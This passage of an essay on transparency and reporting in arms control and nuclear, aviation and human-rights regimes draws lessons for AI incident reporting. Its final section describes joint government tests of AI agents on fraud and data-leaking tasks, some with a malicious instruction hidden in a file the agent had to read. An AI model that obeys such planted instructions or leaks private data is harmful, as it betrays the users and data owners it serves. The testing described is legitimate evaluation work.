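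Withdrawal can also spread among states on the same side. SIPRI reports that Lithuania's exit from the ban on cluster munitions took effect in March 2025, the first time any state had left a humanitarian arms control treaty. Five European states, including Lithuania, soon announced that they would leave the ban on anti-personnel mines, citing Russia's war. These treaties are weapons bans rather than reporting schemes, but the reasoning was similar. The five governments no longer wanted to accept a limit that their most likely enemy did not.

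A withdrawal from one treaty does not always spread to others. The Soviet Union had said that an American exit from the missile defence treaty would be grounds for leaving START I, the predecessor of New START. When the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START I and went on to negotiate another treaty.

Losing the reports makes further withdrawal more likely, because each side has to guess whether the other is keeping its word. Lavrov's promise to respect the old warhead limits depends on American restraint, which Russia can no longer check against American declarations. The State Department already suspected in 2024 that Russia had slightly exceeded the limit. A mistaken belief could now end the arrangement, much as a late return does in the game, and the two sides have no regular meeting in which to correct it.

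The history of the 1988 agreement suggests keeping notification rules separate from larger treaties as a precaution. American and Soviet negotiators had first written the launch notices into their draft of START. The United States proposed signing them separately because the two sides already agreed on the wording and the rest of the treaty was not ready. This also meant that the notices did not depend on later treaties, so Russia could keep the 1988 agreement when it suspended New START, which had its own rules on notices. The substitute may be incomplete, because Ryabkov would not say in 2023 whether the 1988 agreement covered every missile test that New START had obliged Russia to announce.

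## Protecting secrets while disclosing risks

A launch notice is easy to send because a rival can do almost nothing with it. Most other reports reveal more. A list of laboratories that reassures a neighbouring government also shows it which sites to attack in a war, and an account of how a safeguard failed can help someone make it fail again. This trade-off between transparency and security limits what any regime can ask its members to report. Political scientists have used it to explain why governments so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

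### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and argue that rivals could negotiate the same balance of power without paying for the weapons. They find it incomplete to say that rivals don't do this because each fears the other will cheat in secret. A government can show that it is keeping its word by letting the other side inspect, and the fear of cheating doesn't explain why governments refuse to do so.

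Their argument begins with the temptation to cheat. A government that has promised not to arm will keep the promise only if the other side is likely enough to catch it. In their model, with the letters changed, this "transparency requirement" is:

*w* × [*p* + *q* × (1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *w* × *p* × *G* − *m*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and *q* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The bracket is the chance that the cheating comes to light, through either success or detection. *S* is the two sides' combined savings from a deal, *G* is what the cheat gains by succeeding, *m* is the cost of arming, and *w* is the weight on the next period, as in the repeated game.

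Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 in total, and that open conflict today would leave the watching government with 5 and the watched one with 3, so a deal saves 2. Suppose also that successful arming would raise the watched government's 3 to 8, a gain of 5, and that *w* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.1. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of success in each period, the watching government needs at least a 31% chance of detecting it. Faster arming requires closer watching, so if the chance of success is 30%, the minimum rises to 56%.

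Sometimes a government can monitor a rival well enough without the rival's help. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open dockyards where spies and newspapers could follow the work. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, because a country could quickly convert civilian factories to military use and call up conscripts.

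When spies and satellites can't show whether a government is complying, that government has to cooperate by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or sending reports. But this can reveal more than whether it is cheating. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would show that some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". That would have given France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, reason to doubt the guarantee.

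Coe and Vaynman therefore add a "security requirement". Inspections must not reveal so much that the watching government would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. In the example, the watching government's value for conflict starts at 5, and the deal survives only if inspections raise it to no more than about 6.1. If adequate detection would raise it further, no level of openness satisfies both sides and they make no deal. Without this trade-off between detection and security, a deal is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the watched government could keep opening up without risk to itself.

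Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. In the Cold War, negotiators found a way to reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept the same at its own plants. From 1986 it proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The treaty banning these missiles followed in 1987.

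Three famous cases are too few to show how often the trade-off decides the outcome, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) tested a related theory on 24 military technologies. It compared them by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Agreements were easiest for distinctive technologies with few uses, such as long-range missiles. Governments had made almost no agreements on technologies that look alike in both settings and are widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone".

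Critics of arms control offer a simpler explanation. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank, criticises academics for assuming that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. If they will not, better inspection methods do not address the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government set on superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, and that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary.

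Their reply works in the model, where the two sides can bargain over everything they dispute, but real governments often cannot. Russia accepted New START's inspections for years and then suspended the treaty over Ukraine. The inspection rules seem unlikely to have been the main cause, although a defender of the theory could argue that the war made any look inside a Russian bomber base more valuable. Vaynman has since added a political explanation. According to New Books Network's summary, her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. The trade-off can therefore block a deal, but removing it helps only if both sides want one.

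### Giving secrets to an international body

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that governments with evidence of someone else's cheating often want to expose it but fear revealing how they learned of it. A satellite photograph shows how sharp the satellite's camera is, and a quoted conversation may identify an informant. The violator can then hide its work better, so the government often keeps quiet.

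Carnegie and Carson propose an international organisation that receives the evidence, analyses it and acts on it while keeping it secret. They tested this idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. After the agency improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. This goes against the common view that international bodies do most good by publishing what they know. In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, they went further and argued that publicising violations can weaken the rules by showing how common cheating is and how much of a threat it poses.

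The main objection is that secret evidence can compromise the body that relies on it. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to verification but sees risks for both the agencies that supply intelligence and the organisations that receive it. An accused government cannot answer evidence it has not seen, and other members cannot tell whether the organisation is following the facts or the country that supplied them. Carnegie and Carson partly accept this objection, since their solution gives well-informed governments quiet influence. Such an arrangement went badly wrong in Iraq, where the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and gave the government good reason to treat inspectors as spies.

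The IAEA finding has another limit. The agency began using more intelligence in the 1990s, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme and the Cold War ended. Either event could have made governments more willing to share intelligence, regardless of the agency's security measures.

Carnegie and Carson studied intelligence about other countries, while most voluntary regimes ask governments to report on themselves. Confidentiality probably encourages self-reporting too, since about 70% of the biological returns for 2023 are closed to the public and some governments might not send them otherwise. But a government reporting on itself has an extra reason to want secrecy, which is to avoid embarrassment. A body that keeps secrets well will attract reports both from governments protecting sensitive information and from those avoiding embarrassment, and it may struggle to tell them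 apart.

### Six ways to protect a report

Regimes have developed several devices that let members disclose something useful while keeping the rest back. Each has a price for the reader.

| Device | How it protects | Example | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted circulation | Only members can read the report | Most biological returns | Researchers and journalists cannot check it |
| Aggregated figures | A total hides its parts | The warhead totals Washington published in 2023 | Nobody can see what changed at a given base |
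| Delay | Facts lose their military value before release | Arms Register reports on the previous year | The news may come too late to act on |
| Removal of names | Nobody can trace the event to a person or company | NASA's database of aviation incidents | Readers cannot go back with questions |
| Immunity | The reporter escapes some penalties | US pilots who report their own mistakes | The regulator gives up some punishments |
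| Trusted intermediary | An outside body sees everything and passes on only part | NASA, for those pilots | Readers depend on its judgement |

Designers often combine these devices. The missile sensor of 1987 worked like an intermediary that could report only yes or no. Immunity can also cover people who look for problems in someone else's system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal safe harbours for outsiders who test AI models, along with protection for whistleblowers.

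### How pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, opened a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

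A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, can describe what happened on a form and send it to NASA online or by post. Air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can do the same. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report, usually within three working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix the problem, without naming the reporter. The analysts may telephone the reporter for details before they remove names and blur dates and other clues. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date, as proof that the report was made. It adds many of the anonymous accounts to a public, searchable database and prints some in a monthly newsletter.

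That stamped slip protects the pilot from a fine or suspension if the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, though the FAA will still record the violation. The pilot must have reported within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately and must have had no violation in the previous five years. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with names attached.

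By the mid-2020s NASA had received more than two million reports, and about 100,000 now arrive each year. These totals don't measure how often incidents happen, because pilots choose what to report. A pilot who expects a penalty has an extra reason to report, which probably inflates the count of mistakes that the FAA can detect on its own. NASA does not check most reports, and once it has removed the names, nobody can ask the reporter further questions. The system is good at revealing that a hazard exists, which is what TWA's crew had needed to know.

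### How nuclear regulators report to each other

Nuclear power had a similar failure. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake at nearly full power, and part of the core melted.

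The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members are mostly rich countries, set up its Incident Reporting System at about that time, and the IAEA extended it to its own members in 1983. The two agencies now run it jointly as the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. A plant first reports an event to its national regulator, as the law usually requires. A national coordinator, who normally works for the regulator, then decides whether other countries could learn from it. If so, the coordinator describes the sequence of events, causes, safety significance and repairs, and adds standard codes so that others can search for similar cases. The report goes into a password-protected database open to regulators and approved experts in the participating countries. The coordinators meet every year to discuss recent events, and the two agencies occasionally publish overviews of the main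 lessons for the public.

The database holds more than 4,000 reports. In the 2010s it grew by roughly 80 a year, or about one for every five of the world's 400-plus power reactors. The number is small partly because coordinators choose events for the lessons they offer, but this discretion also lets them leave out embarrassing events. Countries differ widely in how much they report, and outsiders cannot measure the gaps because they cannot read the database.

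NASA removes names from its reports and lets anyone read them, so manufacturers and academics can use them. The nuclear system keeps the technical detail that engineers at other plants need, so it restricts who may read its reports. A regime for AI incidents would face the same choice, because a description detailed enough to help another developer may also help an attacker.

### Facts that warn and facts that teach

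The fear that reports will help competitors is older than frontier AI. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the United States rejected one proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about companies' proprietary information. With AI, commercial secrets are often military secrets too, since a training method that puts one company ahead of another could also put one country ahead. By Vaynman and Volpe's two measures, general-purpose AI seems to fall clearly in the dead zone, because the same model can write business software or attack a network, and companies and armies both use the technology widely.

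A report can still be useful if it gives readers enough information to protect themselves but not enough to repeat what happened. For example, it can disclose that a model has crossed a company's threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, or that a safeguard failed and for how long. It can leave out information that would help readers build or break something, such as a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), training details, and the exact method that defeated a safeguard.

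Some facts disclose a risk and a secret at once. Rivals who learn that a model can do something also learn that the goal is reachable, which may be the most useful thing they learn. A developer that hears only that someone else's safeguard failed does not know what to test in its own. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts about security incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Investigators would want an agent's messages, memory and tool use, but the experts warned that such reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. Detailed accounts of how AI systems fail would be worth stealing, so an intermediary needs strong security before it starts collecting them.

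### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI issued a joint statement that comes close to a pure warning (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

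The warning is useful without those details because the remedy does not depend on them. The newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, so a bank can switch to them without knowing which of its older algorithms is affected. Both companies have moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027. If each algorithm had needed a separate repair, most users could not have acted without the details.

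Even from this statement, other laboratories now know that AI models can find such weaknesses and that the newer standards are the wrong place to look. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, the secrecy mainly gives people time to switch and will become less useful each month.

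Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk. The detail also let outsiders check the work. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, an attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result takes more expert effort to check.

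Outside cryptographers cannot do this for the December findings. The companies could have offered partial proof by using their method to recover the secret key for a published public key, which would show that the attack works without showing how. But the choice of key would have revealed too much by identifying the vulnerable algorithm, so the public has to rely on the companies and the governments that know the details.

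### The redactions in METR's assessment

The case for secrecy is weaker for an assessment published a month earlier. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal data and kept the right to remove anything non-public from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

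METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. The redactions seem reasonable because this finding warns readers of a risk, while details of how the company achieved the increase could help others reproduce it. METR had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, which they cannot do when a government leaves something out of its biological returns.

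But a company can also withhold facts that would warn the public. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The omitted sentence about uncertainty would probably not have helped a competitor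 build anything, and it would have shown the public how close the company was to that threshold.

Secrecy also does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. More readers might have found errors or better explanations, but only people at the two organisations could see the evidence. Secrecy also prevents other developers from using the evidence to judge their own progress, and governments from using it to decide how quickly they need to act.

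Members of the British Parliament ran into this problem within weeks. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, acknowledging that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calling this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a case against publishing the assessment did not justify refusing to show it to the committee in confidence, and gave the company until 11 December to provide a copy.

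Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason does not rule out restricted circulation. The company could still fear a leak, since each new reader adds some risk and a parliamentary committee may not have the secure systems that a safety agency has. Carnegie and Carson's argument applies to bodies equipped to protect what they receive. If a committee is not equipped to do so, a government body with cleared technical staff could instead read the full assessment and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions. The committee would have a second opinion on the evidence, though it would still have to take that opinion on trust.

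## Peer review and the use made of reports

Liam Byrne's committee is trying to obtain an assessment that a company wants to keep private. Most voluntary regimes have the opposite problem, because governments submit reports that nobody is required to read. One remedy is peer review, in which other members examine a government's report and question its officials about it.

### Reports with and without readers

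The Arms Trade Treaty's website has a platform where members can exchange information, but in 2026 the treaty's Working Group on Transparency and Reporting noted that nobody had ever used it for that purpose. The secretariat surveyed the members, and the 20 that had answered by March mostly attributed this to governments not knowing what the platform was for. The yearly white paper on arms exports that Norway's government writes for its parliament gets far more attention. Parliament holds public hearings on it with campaigners and industry, a committee makes recommendations, and the full chamber then debates them with the press watching. Officials therefore have reason to expect questions about anything they leave out.

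Few officials who write reports for an international regime have such an audience, so a ministry can spend less time on the reports, or stop writing them, without anyone complaining.

The model of the reporting loop gives a rough idea of how review could affect participation. In its first example, participation settled at *a* / (*k* − *v*) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.6), or 25%, where *a* is the gain from reporting whatever others do, *v* the weight of others' reports and *k* the highest cost. If reviewers' feedback raised *a* to 0.2, participation would settle at 50%. But officials would also have to answer the reviewers' questions, and if that raised *k* to 1.1, it would settle at 40%. With the extra work and no useful feedback, it would fall to 20%, below the 25% without review. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that review can drive members away if it adds work without giving them useful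 feedback.

### How the nuclear safety review works

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force in 1996, has the most developed review of this kind. It is a binding treaty, but it has no inspectors or penalties and relies on its members to examine one another. Its 98 parties are 97 states and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy body. Thirty-seven of the parties have nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down.

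Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety go through a peer review about every three years. Each government submits a report on how it keeps its plants safe and what it has done about the problems that reviewers identified last time. According to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026), reports for the latest round were due on 1 September 2025, other governments had until 15 December to send written questions, and answers were due by 16 March 2026.

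The parties then met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April. They had split into seven groups, each mixing countries with large nuclear programmes, countries with small ones and countries with no plants. In the first week, each government presented its report to its group and took further questions. The group then agreed by consensus on a short review, which could list good practices, areas of good performance, challenges and suggestions. In the second week, all the parties discussed the problems several groups had found, such as ageing staff and extreme weather, and adopted a summary. Governments will have to address their own challenges and suggestions in their reports for the next meeting, in April 2029.

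| Step in the 2026 review | Parties that completed it, out of 98 |
|---|---|
| Sent a national report by the deadline | 74 |
| Sent a national report at all | 85 |
| Asked at least one written question | 65 |
| Attended the meeting | 87 |
| Presented their report to their group | 79 |

The parties asked 5,481 written questions, an average of 56 per member, and left only 79 unanswered. A few governments did much less than the rest. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the questions it received, and Mexico, which has a plant, asked none. China sent its report late.

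The 13 governments that sent no report all lack nuclear power plants, but about 48 of the 61 parties without plants (79%) did report. In the UN Register, by contrast, governments with nothing to declare almost stopped reporting. Review probably explains some of the difference, since a country without plants can use it to question a neighbour that has them. But countries may also join because they are thinking of building a reactor, and a report every three years is less work than one every year. The Arms Trade Treaty also imposes a legal duty to report and has collected about 72% of its older reports, so the legal duty alone does not explain the nuclear figure of 87%.

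The presidents of the 2017 meeting and the 2023 meeting, which combined two rounds, had also complained that members participated only partially. World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for 'commitment and vigilance' on safety* mentions national reports from 79 countries in 2017, so the number of reports has grown a little, along with the membership.

### Polite reviewers

Governments that review one another have a reason to be lenient, because each will soon be reviewed itself. In 2026 the country groups recorded 207 areas of good performance and only 57 suggestions, fewer than one for each country that presented. Each group also has to agree on its reviews by consensus, and the country under review is a member, so it presumably has to accept the wording. *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a notice from the Lithuanian regulator VATESI, announced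 that all the participants had agreed that Lithuania was properly fulfilling its obligations. The groups also applied different standards, despite checklists meant to prevent this, so a good practice in one group might not have counted as one in another.

The written questions are probably more demanding than the verdicts. Even if the final review is mild, a regulator has to explain its decisions to foreign specialists who run similar plants, and it has three months to find any answers it does not know.

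Politeness also has some use when members are at war. In 2026 one party told the others that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The summary does not name the country, but the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said Russia's presence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant prevented Ukraine from regulating it. The parties put their conflicting statements on the plant in a separate report by the meeting's president and still adopted the summary by consensus.

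### Biological returns without an analyst

The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable step. Espona (2024), in *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, a study for UNIDIR, notes that some returns are incomplete or inconsistent from one form to another, but that the support unit has no mandate to assess them. The unit has few staff, and in December 2025 its chief, four other officials and an intern were also running the secretariat of the members' yearly meeting.

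The missing mandate is probably the larger obstacle. If an analyst took two days to read a return and compare it with the previous year's, the record 113 returns would take 226 working days, or about a year's work for one person. Translation would add to the cost. Members could afford this, but many are wary of anything that looks like a judgement. At the working group's August 2025 session, according to CBW Events, delegates said the returns could promote compliance but not assess it. Members have not even asked for an analyst to point out blank fields and contradictions, which would not require judging whether a state was keeping the treaty.

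### The biological peer reviews

France proposed a peer review for the Convention in 2011, a decade after negotiations on verification had collapsed. It took the idea from the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review one another's laws against money laundering. *A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Revill, 2013) examines how other international organisations conduct peer reviews. France held the first exercise in December 2013, and five others followed.

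| Host | Date | Outside experts | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | December 2013 | From nine countries, including China, India and the United States | Controls on dangerous germs and exports, and two laboratories |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | June to November 2015 | None from beyond the three hosts | One another's returns, and five facilities |
| Germany | August 2016 | From 21 countries | A military microbiology institute in Munich |
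| Morocco | May 2017 | From ten countries, including China | The handling of dangerous germs, at five institutions |
| Georgia | November 2018 | From 17 countries | A public health laboratory in Tbilisi |
| Kyrgyzstan | August 2022 | From five countries | A draft biosafety law and related policies |

The peer review by Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands came closest to getting the returns read. Experts from each country first assessed the others' Form A, on laboratories and defence programmes, and Form E, on laws. They met to clear up doubtful points and then visited declared laboratories to check the forms' accuracy. Most of the experts had helped write their own country's return, so they could act on the criticism they received.

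In Munich, four biologists and six observers toured the German institute while a second team of ten monitored the exercise. They could examine rooms and equipment, ask to see documents, interview staff and request photographs. The participants concluded that the institute's work was consistent with the treaty. Morocco's reviewers looked for gaps and advised the government to draw up a list of dangerous materials and set up a body to coordinate its ministries. A year later, Morocco and the United States held a seminar in Rabat to turn the advice into an action plan.

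SIPRI records that in 2018 Russia was making increasingly confrontational claims that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in neighbouring states, most notably Georgia. In response, the Georgian government issued an open call for experts and showed 19 of them around the Richard Lugar Center, the laboratory in Tbilisi. Four entered its high-containment area. The experts reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. No Russian expert took part, and a year later Russia was still questioning whether peer review increased transparency at all. The visit may have reassured the 17 governments that sent experts, but it could not settle the dispute with Russia.

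### Why the exercises never became routine

Espona counts 43 states that took part in at least one exercise, fewer than a quarter of the Convention's members. The United States joined five of the six. No state had a duty to host another exercise. Three hosts, Morocco, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, were outside the European Union, but all three relied on money from Germany or the European Union, so their exercises are weak evidence that the practice was spreading.

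The main objection is that the host chooses the subject, the visitors and what they see. Iran warned of a "false sense of assurance", and Cuba doubted that a wholly voluntary exercise could assess anything. In October 2018, a month before the Georgian visit, Russia complained in a diplomatic note that one exercise created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". They have a point, since a state with a secret weapons programme could invite reviewers to an innocent laboratory. But governments also fill in the written returns as they like, and a visitor can at least ask a follow-up question.

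Some members also feared that voluntary visits would distract from a binding agreement on verification. China took part in the French and Moroccan exercises but insisted in 2022 that such measures should help bring about a verification protocol, not hinder it. A few participants in the French pilot had also said they would prefer formal verification.

The exercises also varied too much to compare. Espona found it unclear whether they had lasting effects, because a review shows a country at one moment and is seldom followed up to check whether the country has filled the gaps. The nuclear review is repeated and includes a check on what happened to the previous suggestions. Espona recommends choosing a more representative group of observers and using templates that specify the focus, the method and the information a host should reveal.

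Supporters tried twice to get the whole membership to endorse the idea. In 2016, thirteen governments proposed that the review conference encourage more states to organise or join such exercises, but the final document left this out. In 2022, France and others proposed an "exchange platform", a regular meeting to compare experiences and compile a compendium of the exercises.

### The working group in 2025 and 2026

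The working group on strengthening the Convention took up the same ideas. Many delegates had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, in time for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary. But CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes how a plan for a special conference in 2025 to set up new bodies on scientific advice and on assistance stopped in December 2024, when Russia disagreed with the others about the group's mandate.

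At the August 2025 session the chair circulated a draft text containing many earlier proposals. Delegates discussed making the returns mandatory, which several supported, and a network to help states complete them, an idea dating from 2012. Some called for more governments to publish their returns. Delegations disagreed over whether the draft should mention peer review and the exchange platform, and had not yet discussed how to organise them.

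The members' yearly meeting that December was due to last three days. It ended on the first day, after the 119 delegations failed to agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). In August 2026 the working group agreed on the text about the returns, but that agreement remains provisional until the group adopts its whole report.

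### Torture reports and the effect of review

The strongest measured evidence that review changes what governments do comes from human rights. The Convention Against Torture requires each member to report within a year of joining and every four years after that. A committee of independent experts questions the government's representatives about the report and publishes recommendations. These reviewers are not peers, but the process otherwise resembles the nuclear review process.

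Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, followed 154 member states from 1988 to 2014. Of these, 53 had been through at least three full rounds. The study measured conduct with a score for how well a state protects people from abuses such as killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention. A score of 0 is average, and each unit is one standard deviation.

A simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed states would mislead, because a state with capable institutions may be more likely both to report and to treat prisoners well. Controlling for institutions in an ordinary regression creates another problem, since an earlier review may have changed them. If a country set up a human rights commission on the committee's advice, controlling for the commission would remove part of the review's effect.

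Creamer and Simmons therefore weighted the data. For each state and year, they estimated the probability of a review from traits such as income, population, democracy, earlier abuses and earlier reviews. They gave more weight to cases whose outcome was unlikely under these estimates. In the simplest version of the method, a reviewed state that had a 20% chance of review counts five times (1 / 0.2), and a reviewed state that had an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. After weighting, the measured traits no longer predict which states go through a review. Creamer and Simmons then compared the states' scores two years later.

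A single review was associated with an improvement of 0.15, which was barely distinguishable from zero, but each additional review of a state was associated with an improvement of about 0.235. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the army and the police. The estimated gain from repeated review is therefore modest but real, if the method has dealt with the differences between states. A companion study of women's rights treaties also found positive changes in domestic policy, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary from Simmons's university.

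The difficulty is that willing states select themselves into reporting. A government that sincerely wants to end torture may report more often and torture less, and no database records its sincerity. Creamer and Simmons calculated how large this hidden difference would have to be to undermine their result. The effect remained significant at the 5% level until reviewed states had a hidden advantage of 0.1 on the score, less than half the estimated effect. A difference that large seems quite possible, since Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 in the year after its Orange Revolution.

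Two findings make pure self-selection less likely. States that never reported began with better scores than the others, but those that went through reviews overtook them. Creamer and Simmons also found in an earlier article that governments are influenced by whether their neighbours report, so some probably report because of social pressure. Autocracies report about as often as democracies, though they often whitewash their record.

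Review seems to work through domestic pressure, which limits how far the finding applies to weapons. The torture committee publishes the reports and its recommendations, and it typically receives more than five alternative accounts for each report, many from campaigners in the country concerned. Newspapers and legislators can then use the material against the government. Most biological returns are closed to the public, and they cover facts such as a laboratory's floor area, which no victims could dispute. Officials may still learn from a confidential review, but the domestic pressure would be much weaker.

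Review did not get every government to report. By the end of 2017, 25 of the torture convention's 162 members had never sent their first report, and another 37 had a later one overdue. The convention's committee has begun to review states that fail to send a first report, using whatever other information it has, so that a government can no longer avoid questions by not reporting.

### Questions and accusations

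Governments might reasonably fear that questions about reports would turn into accusations and drive members away. Even now, few members of the Biological Weapons Convention ask about one another's reports.

Questions feel like accusations when few governments receive them. Suppose a regime has 100 members and the others suspect five of them. If they question those five and, out of curiosity, five more, a government that receives a question has an even chance of being a suspect. If all 100 receive questions every time, the chance is one in 20, and a question reveals nothing about what the others think. The nuclear review works this way, with an average of 56 questions per member. This does not seem to have deterred governments. Seven more states had joined since the previous meeting, although one of them, Liberia, sent no report and did not attend.

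UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) distinguishes legally binding, politically binding and voluntary ways of dealing with doubts about compliance. A complaint to the Security Council belongs to the first category, and governments seldom make one because it amounts to a public accusation. Routine questions from colleagues are far milder. The biological exercises suggest that governments will accept such questions, as even a military laboratory did in Munich, but the hosts were volunteers. A state that expects hostile questions would probably not invite them, and the six exercises don't show how it would respond if every member had to host one.

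### Joint testing of AI models

The nearest thing to peer review among governments on AI is joint testing of models by their technical institutes. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

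The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, tests of safeguards in several languages and of cyber skills in February 2025, and tests of AI agents in July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later one as of November 2026.

Nine members, all except the United States, took part in the third exercise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two models tasks involving fraud and the leaking of private information, in nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read. Two other models judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and people then checked their judgements. The larger agent passed 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller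 one 23%.

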